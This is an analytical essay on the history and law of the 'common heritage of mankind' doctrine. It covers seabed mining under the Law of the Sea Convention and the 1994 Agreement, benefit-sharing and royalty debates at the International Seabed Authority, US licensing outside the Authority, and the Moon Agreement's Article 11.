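American officials also objected that their taxpayers would finance a competitor to American companies. Suppose the Enterprise's first mine cost $1 billion and sold $500 million of metal a year. Governments would lend half the cost interest-free, which at 10 per cent would save the Enterprise $50 million a year until it began to repay. Its exemption from a 5 per cent charge on sales would save another $25 million. The two savings equal 15 per cent of sales, and the Enterprise would also receive a site already surveyed by a private miner. Supporters replied that the Enterprise would start with no staff, experience or equipment, and that the subsidy was part of the deal that gave private companies access. The Group of 77 had given up its demand that the Authority control all the mining, and the right to mine through the Enterprise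 would have been little compensation if the Enterprise could never open.

Both sides treated the voting rules as a matter of principle. In the Assembly the United States would have had one vote, like Malta, while paying a quarter of the early costs. The Council was more favourable to investors, but many of its decisions needed a two-thirds or three-quarters majority of those voting. If all 36 members voted, blocking a decision took thirteen votes under the two-thirds rule and ten under the three-quarters rule, and the Western industrial states could not count on having that many seats. Defenders of the text replied that shareholders vote according to capital, but the Authority was acting for common owners with equal standing, so there was no reason to weight votes by investment. This reply assumes the Group of 77's reading of "common heritage", which was the point in dispute.

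The American objection to the amendment procedure was formally strong. Under the US Constitution a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but the review conference could have changed the mining rules for the United States even after the Senate had refused. The Convention's defenders answered that this could not happen until two decades after mining began, that existing contracts were safe, and that any party could leave on a year's notice. They might have added that amendments to the UN Charter also bind every member, including the United States, once two-thirds have ratified them. Those two-thirds must include the five permanent members of the Security Council, however, and the United States is one of them, so its objection to the review conference comes down to the lack of a veto.

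No mine was close to opening in 1982, so the immediate cost of the treaty to American companies was small. This probably gave extra weight to the objection about precedent. In 1974 the General Assembly had called for a New International Economic Order, a programme to change world trade in favour of poor countries. *Navigating Towards a Well-Being Economy* traces it to dependency theory, which held that unfair trade built into the world economy moved value from South to North. Negotiators were discussing codes on technology transfer and commodity prices in other forums, and the Moon Agreement had been open for signature since 1979. A Western government that accepted compulsory sales of technology for the seabed would find it harder to refuse them elsewhere. Supporters of the Convention could reply that its rules applied only to a place that no country owned. But Reagan's officials had some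 basis for making the connection, because the Group of 77 did see the seabed as part of its larger programme.

### Locke on the ocean floor

Robert Goldwin, a political theorist then at the American Enterprise Institute, made a philosophical argument for the resistance. In "Locke and the Law of the Sea" (*Commentary*, June 1981), he drew on John Locke's account of property to argue that something can begin as the common possession of mankind without everyone having a claim to what one person makes of it.

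In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke argued that the earth and its fruits originally belong to all people in common, but are of no use to anyone until somebody takes them. If the taker first needed everyone's permission, he reasoned, people would starve in the midst of plenty. He held that people own their labour, so they make something from the common store their own by mixing their labour with it. He also attributed nearly all the value of useful products to labour, putting its share at nine-tenths and then at ninety-nine hundredths. He applied the argument even to the sea, saying that a fish belongs to whoever takes it from the ocean, "that great and still remaining common of mankind".

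A nodule at 4,000 metres fits this account well, because it was worth nothing for millions of years and only labour and capital can turn it into nickel. Goldwin held that letting miners mine was the way to benefit mankind, because cheaper metal helps those who buy it. If a regime required miners in advance to share their gains with everyone, they might not mine at all, and there would be no gains to share.

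Locke's own text reveals some of the gaps in this argument. Locke allowed people to take from the commons only where "enough, and as good" remained for others. The ocean floor holds many nodules, but rich deposits on ground smooth enough for a collector are much scarcer, and early miners would choose those. Locke also wrote that where people hold land in common by agreement, as in an English village, no one may enclose it without the other commoners' consent. Developing states could say that the 1970 Declaration had put the seabed in the same position. Goldwin could have answered that Locke contrasted the village common with what is common to all mankind, and that the Declaration was not a binding treaty.

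How much of a resource's value comes from labour is also an empirical question, and the answer differs between resources. By the costs and prices that Pardo quoted in 1967, between 29 and 72 per cent of the metal's value would have been left after costs, a surplus that economists call rent. Some of it would have rewarded the companies' risk and invention, but the rest would have come from the richness of the deposit, which no miner created. If costs were close to the price of the metal, there would be little or no rent, and Goldwin's claim that miners create the value would be nearly right. His argument is therefore stronger against levies that ignore profit than against the steep charges that the Convention placed on returns above 20 per cent.

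Another difficulty is that Locke's theory gives miners only the nodules they have lifted, while the companies wanted exclusive rights over tens of thousands of square kilometres that they had surveyed but not mined. Surveying is labour too, but Grotius's freedom of the seas would let a rival ship gather nodules from the same ground. To keep that ship away, a company had to persuade others to respect its boundary, and they could reasonably ask for something in return.

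### The developing states and their divisions

The Group of 77 presented its demands as a claim of ownership rather than a request for aid. If the minerals belonged to mankind, then a farmer in landlocked Mali was already a part-owner, and a royalty was payment for using somebody else's property. On this view, the industrial states were offering to pay for the minerals while denying their owners a vote. Developing states also argued that an equal right to mine meant little to a country without ships, engineers or credit. The Enterprise, the reserved areas and the technology rules were meant to make that right usable. Developing states regarded the American act of 1980 and its European counterparts as unlawful, because a few governments were dividing among themselves a seabed that they had agreed in 1970 nobody could appropriate.

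That case was strongest on ownership and weaker on the claim that Part XI would deliver much, since a single mine could have paid each country at most a trivial sum. The group's members also wanted different things. Zaire and Zambia exported cobalt and copper, Gabon exported manganese, and Chile and Peru depended on copper. These countries had reason to want little or no seabed mining, while countries without such exports stood to gain from royalties and cheaper metals. Canada, a rich country and one of the world's largest nickel producers, shared the poor exporters' interest and pressed for limits on production.

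The nickel ceiling shows that nickel exporters had the most influence on the text. Good Pacific nodules contain very roughly one part of cobalt to every five or six of nickel, so a mine producing the maximum of 46,500 tonnes of nickel could also have brought up around 8,000 tonnes of cobalt. The world mined about 30,000 tonnes of cobalt a year at the time, and a few such mines could have ruined the market without breaching the limit. The vague promise of compensation therefore mattered more than the cap to Zaire, a cobalt exporter.

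The Soviet Union sided fully with neither camp. Its diplomats supported developing states' rhetoric against Western monopolies, but they did not much like the idea of a strong international corporation and wanted the mining rights to go to states. They insisted on Council seats for the socialist countries and on limits on how many sites one country's companies could hold. As a naval power with a large fishing fleet, the Soviet Union also shared many American interests in the rest of the Convention. It abstained in April 1982 for a narrower reason, related to the protection of early investors.

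Two former US negotiators criticized the refusal. Elliot Richardson, who led the delegation under Carter, argued that rejecting the treaty would defeat the miners' own purpose, since no bank would lend a billion dollars against a title that more than a hundred governments considered void. Leigh Ratiner, a senior member of Reagan's delegation, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in summer 1982 that the administration could have won substantial improvements by bargaining more flexibly. The United States issued four exploration licences in 1984, and their holders never opened a mine. This is consistent with Richardson's prediction, but low metal prices would probably have stopped them under any legal regime.

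### Submarines, straits and early investors

Richardson also worried about navigation rights, which the conference had linked to the seabed terms in what negotiators called a package deal. Many countries were extending their territorial seas from 3 miles to 12, which threatened to close the strip of high seas running through more than a hundred straits. In territorial waters, the ordinary rule of innocent passage requires submarines to surface and gives aircraft no right to fly overhead. The American and Soviet navies wanted a stronger right of transit passage through straits and free movement through the new 200-mile economic zones. Developing states, including several that bordered the straits, had the votes to refuse. They accepted these navigation rules as part of a single text that also gave them Part XI. Article 309 forbids reservations, so no party could accept only the navigation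 rules or only Part XI.

The United States did not join the Convention, but in March 1983 Reagan declared that it would treat the Convention's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. On the same day he claimed a 200-mile economic zone for the United States. Tommy Koh of Singapore, the conference's last president, had already rejected this approach. He argued that transit passage was a new right that states had created by agreement, so a state outside the Convention could not claim it. Koh's account of the negotiations was more accurate, but American warships and aircraft kept using the straits, and few coastal states were willing to stop them. Because navigation rights were so hard to withhold from the United States, they gave developing states much less leverage over it than the drafters had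 hoped.

Separating Part XI from the rest of the Convention can also work against the country that does it. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that customary duties to prevent pollution and assess environmental harm bind the United States when it licenses mining outside the Authority, because those duties do not depend on the "allocative bargain" of Part XI. If that is right, a state can avoid sharing benefits but is still responsible for sediment that drifts out of its licensed area.

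The conference made its main concession to the companies in a resolution attached to the Convention. The resolution protected "pioneer investors", those who had spent at least $30 million on seabed mining by the start of 1983 (1985 for developing states), with a tenth of it on surveying a particular site. A registered pioneer got the exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres, half of which it would later give back, and priority over newcomers when the Authority allocated production. It still had to offer a second site of equal value for the Enterprise and developing states. The resolution named France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union as potential pioneers, along with four multinational consortia in which American companies had a large part.

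The Soviet Union complained that the terms were unequal. It had to sign the Convention for its own enterprise to qualify as a pioneer, whereas a consortium needed only one of its members' home states to sign. American companies could therefore benefit through their partners even if the United States did not sign. The Soviet Union nevertheless signed in December 1982. India, France, Japan and the Soviet Union all registered as pioneers in 1987, but none of the four consortia did.

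### What changed in 1994

By 1990 each side had a reason to reopen the text. The Convention needed 60 ratifications to come into force, and nearly all those it had came from developing countries. These countries were about to get an Authority without most of the governments that could fund it or supply mining companies. Industrial states wanted the rest of the Convention to be firmly established. Metal prices had stayed low, and the collapse of communism had weakened support for a large public mining company. UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar began informal consultations that year, and on 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an "implementing" agreement by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. The name is misleading because the Agreement prevails over Part XI where the two conflict.

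| Subject | 1982 text | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Contractors must sell to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it cannot buy elsewhere | The duty no longer applies; the Enterprise buys on the open market or enters joint ventures |
| Production | Annual ceiling tied to nickel consumption | No ceiling; world trade rules limit subsidies and discrimination |
| The Enterprise's first mine | Governments lend half the cost and guarantee the rest | No duty to finance it; the Enterprise must start through joint ventures |
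| Miners' payments | Fixed schedules and $1 million a year from signature | No annual fee before production; rates to be comparable with mining on land |
| Council decisions | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, according to subject | Usually two-thirds, but a majority of any chamber can block |
| Amendment | A review conference could change the system for every party | The special conference procedure no longer applies |
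| Producers on land | Production ceiling and possible compensation | Assistance from the Authority's surplus funds and voluntary gifts |
| Reserved areas | Half of every proposed site | Kept, with first refusal for the original contractor as joint-venture partner |
| Sharing the proceeds | Equitable sharing, under rules that need consensus in the Council | Kept, with a Finance Committee advising first |

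The technology provisions show how much the terms changed. According to *Ocean Science Diplomacy can Be a Game Changer*, the Agreement required developing countries to obtain technology on open-market terms or through joint ventures, subject to the protection of property rights. If the Enterprise or a developing state cannot get the technology it needs, the Authority may ask contractors and their sponsoring governments to cooperate, a much weaker power than its old one to fine a contractor or end its contract.

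The new voting system divides the Council's 36 members into chambers. Four large consumers or importers of the metals form one chamber, four of the largest investors in seabed mining another, and four major exporters a third. The developing countries among the other 24 members form the last. If members can't reach consensus, a decision on substance needs two-thirds of the votes, and a majority in any chamber can block it. Three investor states can therefore block a proposal that the other 33 members support. The developing countries' chamber is several times larger, so it needs far more votes to do the same. Investors have even more protection when they apply to mine. To reject a plan that the technical commission has recommended, the Council needs two-thirds of its members voting, including a majority in every chamber, so two of the four investor states can prevent its rejection.

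The Agreement also promised the United States a consumer seat on the Council if it joined, by reserving one for the country with the largest economy when the Convention came into force. That seat addressed the objection about amendments too. Under the ordinary procedure, three-quarters of the parties can still ratify a change to the mining rules that binds everyone, but the Council must first approve it by consensus, so any member can block it. A seat would therefore have given the United States the veto it lacked in 1982. The Agreement gave the largest contributors seats on the Finance Committee for as long as the Authority depends on members' dues. Decisions of substance there also need consensus.

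### Did the doctrine survive?

The Agreement did not change the rule against appropriation, the Authority's role as the only body that can license mining in the Area for the Convention's parties, the reservation of half of each site, or the duty to share benefits equitably. If common heritage means Nixon's version, with common ownership, international licences and a royalty, the Agreement secured it by bringing in most of the industrial states. Germany, Japan, France, Britain and Russia became parties within a few years.

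The developing states' additions to that version fared much worse. Without finance, technology or a production cap, the Enterprise became a company that would exist only if some miner wanted it as a partner. Non-contributors kept a claim to part of the proceeds but lost most of their means of becoming miners themselves. The doctrine still has practical effect, since no party may claim the seabed and a miner must give up half its site, but the result is far from Pardo's hope of changing the relationship between rich and poor. The disagreement over the principle's meaning has also outlasted the negotiations. *Science at the Secretariat of the International Seabed Authority* describes its interpretation as contested in several current ocean negotiations, and links one reading of it to mining exploration having become the main activity in the Area.

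### Why the United States still stayed out

The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, and in October President Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate together with the Convention. The changes had met nearly all of Reagan's objectives, but the Republicans won the Senate the next month, and Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, would not take up the treaty. After he left, the committee approved it unanimously in 2004 and by 17 votes to 4 in 2007, but the full Senate did not vote on it either time.

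Opponents could no longer object to compulsory technology transfer, so they argued mainly about sovereignty. Jeane Kirkpatrick, Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, told senators in 2004 that ratification would reduce the country's capacity for self-government and self-defence. Others objected to paying royalties to an international body, particularly on oil from the outer shelf, or feared that foreign judges would use the Convention's environmental rules against American companies. The treaty's supporters included President George W. Bush, the heads of the armed forces, the US Chamber of Commerce and the oil industry. In 2012 six generals and admirals testified for it at one hearing. Within a month, 34 Republican senators had declared they would vote against it, just enough to deny it the two-thirds majority it needed.

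*Assessing the feasibility of deep-seabed mining of polymetallic nodules* calls the Convention's "effective prohibition" of seabed mining the main American objection. That phrase is too strong for a system that issues mining contracts, especially after 1994. The same paper reports that Lockheed Martin, an American firm, held exploration contracts through a British subsidiary, which is a better clue to why companies did not push harder for ratification. The navy already enjoyed most of the navigation rights in practice. Because the main beneficiaries could manage without ratification, senators who disliked the treaty on principle faced little pressure to change their minds. The United States had still not joined by 2026, when it began to license commercial mining in the Pacific under an act that Congress had passed as a stopgap in 1980.

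## What became of the Enterprise and the promised sharing?

Thirty-two years after the 1994 Agreement, the International Seabed Authority has no mining revenue to share, because governments and companies are still only exploring the Area. Bombaka and Tippet (2026), in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, counted 31 exploration contracts in February 2026 and no commercial mine. Greenpeace, which opposes seabed mining, commissioned their study. The Authority's list, *Exploration Contracts*, has 32 because it still includes one that a Brazilian company renounced in 2021. Nineteen of the contracts are for nodules, and seven of those cover reserved areas.

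So far, member states have paid money to the Authority rather than received it. They cover its running costs, which the Finance Committee put at about $10 million a year in the International Seabed Authority's *Development of rules, regulations and procedures on the equitable sharing* (2021). The smallest members each pay 0.01 per cent of that, or about $1,000 a year. The committee did not expect mining revenue to replace these payments until after 2030.

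Mining has not started partly because the Authority has not finished its mining code, the regulations for commercial production. In June 2021 Nauru tried to speed up the work by invoking a clause of the 1994 Agreement that gives the Council two years to complete the regulations. BusinessLIVE's *Push to speed up deep-sea mining talks riles African states* (2021) reported that African governments objected, saying no mining should begin until the payment rules properly compensated humanity for its minerals and miners on land for their losses. The deadline passed in July 2023. Some lawyers think the Council could now approve a mine without regulations, but most member states disagree, and about forty want a moratorium or a pause. In July 2025 the African Group (2025) was still urging members to finalise the code, and a year later the negotiations continued.

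### Two partners for the Enterprise

The Enterprise has never operated independently. The Authority's secretariat performs its few functions, and under the 1994 Agreement the Council considers making it independent only when the Council approves another operator's mine or receives an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise. Two prospective partners have expressed interest in a joint venture.

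Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company, proposed a venture in October 2012 to develop eight blocks of the reserved areas. Under the terms in the International Seabed Authority's *Proposal for a joint venture operation with the Enterprise* (2013), Nautilus would spend about $550,000 over three years using existing data to prepare a resource estimate and a financial model. It would also pay the Authority $100,000 a year. The Authority would negotiate with Nautilus "with priority". If the contractors that had given up the blocks then used their right of first refusal, they would have to pay Nautilus three times its costs.

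The terms gave Nautilus priority over other applicants for little in return. In July 2013 the Council decided that it was "premature" for the Enterprise to function independently. According to the International Seabed Authority, the Council also thought the proposal should no longer hold up developing countries' applications for reserved areas. Nautilus had wanted blocks contributed by British and Belgian contractors, among others. A Singaporean company took over a British-contributed area in 2015, and a Cook Islands company took the Belgian one in 2016. The Enterprise therefore lost these sites as well as its prospective partner, though the Council's caution looks sensible in hindsight, since Nautilus ran out of money in 2019 after failing to open a mine off Papua New Guinea.

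Poland made the second approach in April 2018, seeking to explore for cobalt-rich crusts, which coat underwater mountains. Eden Charles, whom the Authority had appointed to handle the proposal, negotiated with a Polish delegation for two days that December. Charles (2019) was optimistic in *Letter dated 17 December 2018 from the Special Representative of the Secretary-General*, but the draft did not yet identify the blocks or settle how long the venture would last. Poland had not passed the necessary legislation. The negotiators also did not know what "sound commercial principles" meant, though the 1994 Agreement requires every joint venture to follow them. The talks produced no joint venture.

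Choosing crusts made an agreement harder to reach. Nodule applicants must give up half their site, but the Council lets applicants for crusts and for sulphides (deposits around hot springs) offer the Enterprise a future stake in a joint venture instead. All the sulphide applicants and three of the four crust contractors had done so by 2024, according to the International Seabed Authority (2024). The Enterprise therefore had only one reserved area for crusts, 3,000 square kilometres that Russia had contributed. At the other crust sites and all the sulphide sites, it has only an option to invest, which is worth nothing until the Enterprise exists and can use it.

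Charles also described a circular problem in which the Enterprise needed a joint venture to become independent but had nobody of its own to negotiate one. When he wrote, the post of interim director-general had been vacant since 2013. Meanwhile, states were negotiating the mining code without input from the Enterprise, although the code would bind it like any other contractor. Industrial states had no reason to hurry, and the 1994 Agreement had freed every government from paying for the Enterprise's first mine.

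### Nauru, Tonga and Kiribati

Developing states have used the reserved areas without the Enterprise. By 2024 the Authority had allocated them 502,411 square kilometres, a little over a third of all the nodule ground that contractors had given up. Nauru's company received four pieces in 2011, from areas that German, Russian and eastern European contractors had contributed. Tonga's company received six pieces, from German, Japanese, South Korean and French contributions. Its contract runs from January 2012 to January 2027, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Tonga Offshore Mining Limited*. Kiribati's company received ground from the South Korean contribution. Each of the three companies holds about 75,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Ireland. More than a quarter of the ground allocated to developing states went to companies sponsored by China and Singapore, which count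 as developing states here although China is a great power and Singapore is richer than most of Europe.

Nobody can be sure that the reserved halves were as good as the halves the applicants kept. The contractors sampled some places every 10 to 15 kilometres and others only every 100, and they used different methods to measure the nodules and map the seabed. The Authority found the data inadequate for classifying the deposits by ordinary mining standards, so its check that the halves were equal in value must have been rough.

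Nauru, Tonga and Kiribati had neither ships nor mining engineers, so they worked with foreign companies. Nautilus owned Tonga's contractor when the contractor applied. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm listed in New York, later acquired the Tongan and Nauruan contractors. It also worked under contract with Kiribati's state-owned contractor. Annex III requires that developing states "effectively control" any company that applies for a reserved area. The Authority has apparently accepted local incorporation and regulation as control. If control meant owning the shares, the Nauruan and Tongan contractors would not qualify today.

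In return for their sponsorship, Nauru and Tonga receive annual fees, training and community programmes, and would receive a payment on nodules recovered. The Algerian diplomat Remaoun explained in *Statement on behalf of The African Group* (2019) that such terms tend to be poor because a sponsoring state does not own the minerals and a dissatisfied contractor can look for another sponsor among the Authority's members. Remaoun estimated from talks with sponsors that their special payments were unlikely to exceed 1 per cent of profits.

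### What a sponsor must do

Sponsorship also brings duties. In 2010 Nauru asked the Council to seek a legal opinion because it feared being liable for damage it could not afford to pay for. The Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 opinion largely eased that fear, although the Chamber refused to give poor sponsors a more lenient general rule on liability.

A sponsor's main duty is to make sure that its company obeys the Convention and its contract. The judges called this an obligation of due diligence: the state must do its best but does not guarantee the result. It must pass laws and enforce them, and a private agreement with the company is not enough. The sponsor also has some direct duties of its own. It must apply a precautionary approach, require best environmental practices and an environmental impact assessment, and let victims of damage seek compensation in its courts. (Precaution may demand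 more of a rich sponsor than of a poor one, because the judges drew that duty from a 1992 declaration that takes states' capabilities into account.)

If the company causes damage, the sponsor is liable only if its failure to meet its own duties led to the damage. If the sponsor did everything required and the company cannot pay, nobody has to cover the loss. The judges suggested a trust fund to fill this gap. Nauru had also asked whether a sponsor answers for processing and transport at sea. The judges said it answers for lifting the nodules and separating out waste on the ship, but not for carrying the ore to land and refining it there.

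Nauru could therefore limit its liability by passing a good law and enforcing it. Passing the law is easy, but a country of about 12,000 people will find it hard to inspect a machine several kilometres underwater, or to fine the company that pays for its regulator.

It is debatable whether this arrangement gives Nauru the participation the Convention promised or only lets Nauru sell its right to participate. The Metals Company's *Sponsoring States* presents the arrangement as a chance for Nauru to diversify its economy, and without a foreign partner Nauru's reserved ground would probably have stayed idle. But Nauru mainly supplies its legal status as a developing state, which lets a Canadian company into ground set aside for others. The company gets the nodules and most of the engineering experience, and a landlocked country with nothing to sponsor gets no part of the fee.

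Kiribati did somewhat better because it owned its contractor. When The Metals Company ended its agreement with Kiribati in January 2025, giving up a third of its exploration area, Kiribati kept the contract and began talking to China, as Radio Free Asia's *Pacific nation of Kiribati explores deep sea mining deal with China* (2025) reported. The company told AFP that Kiribati's rights were "less commercially favourable" than its other projects, according to *Kiribati eyes deep-sea mining deal with China*. The ground may simply have been poorer, or Kiribati may have negotiated better terms for itself.

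### How much should miners pay?

Countries that do not sponsor mining depend on the royalty for their share. The 1994 Agreement requires royalty rates to be comparable with those for mining on land. To help set them, the Authority asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to model a nodule mine's finances. In early 2019 the Council was discussing a royalty of 2 per cent of the metal's value in the first years and 4 per cent later.

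Speaking for 47 member states, Remaoun told the Council that these rates would give the Authority 6 per cent of a mine's profits, whereas governments normally take 40 to 70 per cent from mines on land. In the African Group's own model, the miner would earn 27 per cent a year on its investment. Quadrupling the royalty would reduce this return only to 25 per cent, while using an earlier MIT forecast of metal prices would raise it to 39 per cent. Remaoun concluded that it made little sense to fine-tune the royalty to a target return, because a small error in the price forecast would matter more.

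The 27 per cent figure was probably too optimistic. The African Group assumed full production from the first year and valued a tonne of nodules at $974, compared with MIT's $897. Both assumptions raise the projected return and so make a larger royalty look affordable. Bombaka and Tippet also cite recent studies that cast doubt on whether nodules can earn a profit at current prices. If those studies are right, no royalty will bring in much, because there is little surplus to tax.

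A later version of the MIT proposal set the rate at 2 per cent for five years and 6 per cent after that. A mine selling $500 million of metal a year would pay $10 million at first and $30 million later, compared with $25 million and $60 million under the simple schedule of 1982. MIT chose these rates to raise the most revenue for the Authority, assuming that miners needed an after-tax return above 17.5 per cent and paid their sponsoring state a 25 per cent tax on profits (African Group 2022). But the African Group found that two-thirds of the published sponsorship agreements fully exempted the contractor from that tax. Those contractors would keep the money that MIT had assumed they would pay in tax.

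The group therefore proposed an additional royalty of 6 per cent, from which contractors could deduct the profits tax they paid to their sponsor. On sales of $500 million, the royalty would be $30 million. The Authority would get $20 million of this if the sponsor collected $10 million in tax, and the full $30 million if the sponsor collected none. As long as the tax was no more than $30 million, the contractor would pay the same total, so a sponsor could no longer attract companies by exempting them. The African Group (2023) also wanted a charge on the sale of mining rights, since a contractor could otherwise sell its licence for hundreds of millions of dollars and pay mankind nothing. In 2025 the Council was still working on an "equalisation" measure similar to the additional royalty.

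### Dividing $500 million

The Finance Committee has studied how to divide the money, though no state has yet agreed to a formula. It first had to decide who counts as mankind. The Convention mentions peoples without independence, but they have no seat at the Authority, and the committee could not see how to get money to them. It also thought it unfair for states outside the Convention to benefit in the same way as members that had paid dues for years. It therefore assumed that only states parties that had paid their dues would receive anything, whether or not they had invested in mining.

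The formula that performed best in the committee's tests starts from population, because every person has an equal claim to a common heritage, and adjusts for income, because the Convention favours developing states. Let P be a state's share of the members' total population, and let w be the members' average income per head divided by that state's own. The state's share S of the money is

S = √(w × P) ÷ (the sum of √(w × P) over all member states).

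India and China, for example, have about equal populations, but China's income per head in the committee's data is 4.9 times India's. India therefore receives 2.17 times as much as China, which is the square root of 4.9 with a small correction for population. The square root also reduces the effect of population differences, so a country with a hundred times as many people as another and the same income per head gets ten times as much money.

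The committee tested its formulas on a notional $500 million. Its percentages give these sums, with payments per person worked out from populations in the late 2010s:

| State | Share of the money | Payment | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 7.23% | $36,150,000 | 3 cents |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 3.50% | $17,500,000 | 21 cents |
| China | 3.34% | $16,700,000 | 1 cent |
| Tuvalu | 0.0125% | $62,500 | about $5.50 |
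| Nauru | 0.0042% | $21,000 | about $1.75 |

(By the formula itself, Nauru's population and income should give it about twice the listed share, so the committee's table may contain a slip. The payment would still be under $50,000.)

India's $36 million could build some schools but would be too small to notice in its national budget. Nauru's payment would not cover one official's salary and travel to the Authority's meetings in Jamaica. The square root still gives small states far more per person than large ones. Without it, India would get nearly 28 per cent of the money and Nauru less than $5,000.

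Even $500 million a year is optimistic. Bombaka and Tippet assumed that three mines would open in 2028 and three more in 2031, all paying the 2 and 6 per cent royalty. After the Authority paid its expenses and compensated countries that mine on land, it would have about $70 million a year left until 2030, $365 million until 2035 and $709 million after that, in 2018 dollars. Using a newer formula by the economist Dale Squires, they calculated that an average African member would receive $344,000 a year at first and $3.4 million in the final period. An average Pacific island state would receive $46,000, rising to $468,000. They also report that companies would take 94 to 98 per cent of the revenue, but companies would have to pay for ships, fuel and refining out of that share, so it does not show how the profits would be divided.

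The committee worried that payments this small might "be dissipated", and suggested a fund for deep-sea research and training instead, because knowledge of the deep sea is a public good. Hackman (2021), on behalf of the African Group, welcomed a fund but wanted it to pay for climate and disease programmes too. She opposed a proposal to repay members' past contributions before sharing anything, because it would leave less for everyone. Her objection has some force, because large contributors would get the biggest refunds and developing states would wait longer.

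A fund may well be the better use of a small sum. But as Bombaka and Tippet point out, the members would choose it largely because there was too little to distribute. Some committee members also doubted that it would favour developing states, as the Convention requires. A country with many oceanographers can do more with new research than a country with none.

### Mining without the Authority

The United States may reduce the sum further. On 24 April 2025 Donald Trump signed *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources*, an order telling the commerce secretary to speed up exploration licences and mining permits in international waters under the American act of 1980. The order did not itself license a mine. It asked officials to report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism was feasible, so the administration had not ruled out sharing. But the tax that Congress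 created in 1980 to fund such sharing had expired in 1990, and no American law now requires miners to pay other countries anything.

Five days later The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for a permit to mine 25,160 square kilometres of the area that Nauru's company was exploring under its contract with the Authority. If the United States grants the permit, the subsidiary could mine a site that another contractor surveyed and gave up for the benefit of developing states, and would pay the Authority no royalty. The company had planned to apply to the Authority in June 2025 but said in May that it would not.

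Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, replied that the United States had no right to issue permits there and that bypassing the Authority "not only breaches international law, but also erodes trust", RNZ (2025) reported. China's foreign ministry also said the American order violated international law. Nauru stayed with The Metals Company. Under a revised agreement, it keeps its existing benefits and gains "continuity benefits" once its own contractor or any other subsidiary of the company begins commercial production, according to Reuters' *TMC the Metals Company Inc. and Nauru Update Sponsorship Agreement* (2025). Tonga accepted similar terms, Offshore Source reported. Nauru and Tonga, two of the states that the reserved areas were meant to help, could therefore earn money from a mine that pays nothing to the others.

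In July 2026 the Authority's Assembly considered asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber for another opinion, this time on mining by states outside the Convention. One draft question was whether the ban on appropriating the Area had become customary law, which would bind the United States too. Some participants wanted to defer the request. The Centre for Community & Oceanic Law's *Statement* (2026) argued that the question went beyond the Authority's mandate. It added that even a favourable answer might achieve little, since the United States could claim to be a persistent objector, a state exempt from a customary rule because it opposed the rule from the start.

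That defence would be awkward for the United States, which voted for the 1970 Declaration and disclaimed sovereignty over the seabed in its 1980 act. Its better argument is that lifting nodules is a freedom of the high seas and appropriates only the nodules. An opinion could matter more to the Convention's parties, since Article 137 forbids them to recognise rights in the Area's minerals acquired outside the Convention's rules. The Metals Company has tested its nodules at a smelter in Japan, which is a party to the Convention.

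## Why did so few states join the Moon Agreement?

The Moon Agreement extended the common heritage of mankind to the Moon in 1979, but without the detailed rules that governments were then negotiating for the seabed. It created no mining authority or reserved areas and set no royalty, and its parties promised only to agree on a regime when mining was close. The General Assembly adopted the text without a vote, yet only 17 states are parties. Countries with space programmes were wary of what the later rules might contain, and most developing countries probably saw too little benefit in the promise to ratify the agreement.

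### Article 11

The doctrine is in Article 11 of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979). The treaty also applies to asteroids and the other planets, but the simplest example of a resource it covers is the ice near the Moon's poles. The ice lies in craters that sunlight never reaches, and astronauts could drink it or split it into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel.

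Paragraph 1 declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, but adds that this idea "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement". A government could therefore accept the phrase without accepting whatever it came to mean at the seabed conference. Paragraph 2 repeats an older ban on claims of sovereignty. Paragraph 3 adds that no state, organisation, company or person can own the Moon's surface, the ground beneath it or "natural resources in place", and that building a base gives the builder no title to the land. Because the ban on owning resources covers only those "in place", it does not stop a company from owning ice that it has dug out of a crater.

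Paragraph 4 allows all parties to explore and use the Moon on an equal basis. In paragraph 5 they agree to set up an international regime to govern the exploitation of the Moon's resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". The treaty does not specify who decides when that is, or what happens if the parties cannot agree on a regime. Paragraph 6 requires them to report any resources they find.

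Paragraph 8 requires all activities involving resources to be compatible with the purposes of the future regime and with Article 6, which lets scientific expeditions take samples and use local materials to support their missions. A research base could therefore make its own oxygen from the ice without waiting for a regime, while a company selling rocket fuel would have to rely on the general right of use in paragraph 4.

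Paragraph 7 lists the regime's main purposes, which are the orderly development and rational management of the resources, wider opportunities to use them, and an equitable sharing of the benefits among all the parties. The sharing is to give special consideration to developing countries and to countries that have contributed "either directly or indirectly" to exploring the Moon, but the Moon Agreement does not rank the two groups. The Law of the Sea Convention's article on benefits has no such clause for contributors. The Convention protects them through mining contracts and Council seats instead.

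Suppose that a regime distributes $500 million a year, a fraction *a* of it by need and the rest by contribution. A poor country with no space programme might be entitled to 2 per cent of the money for need and none of the money for contribution. It would get $9 million if *a* is 0.9 and $1 million if *a* is 0.1. A rich country that did 60 per cent of the exploring would get $30 million in the first case and $270 million in the second. Both divisions give special consideration to need and to effort, so the poor country could not use paragraph 7 to insist on the $9 million.

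Effort is also hard to measure. Australia has never sent anyone to the Moon, but its antennas relayed the television pictures of the first landing, which looks like an indirect contribution. India is a developing country and has landed a spacecraft on the Moon, so it could claim on both grounds if it ratified the treaty. Until then it has no claim, and neither does any other country outside the treaty, however poor, because the benefits are shared among the parties rather than among all of mankind.

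### Province and heritage

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 uses a weaker phrase than "common heritage". It makes the exploration and use of outer space "the province of all mankind", to be carried out for the benefit of all countries. That phrase describes an activity open to everyone, whereas common heritage describes a thing in which everyone already has an interest. The treaty bans national appropriation of the Moon, but it does not mention mining, create a managing body or oblige anyone to share revenue. A country that sold lunar ice could say it was benefiting everyone by making space travel cheaper, which is close to Goldwin's argument about nodules.

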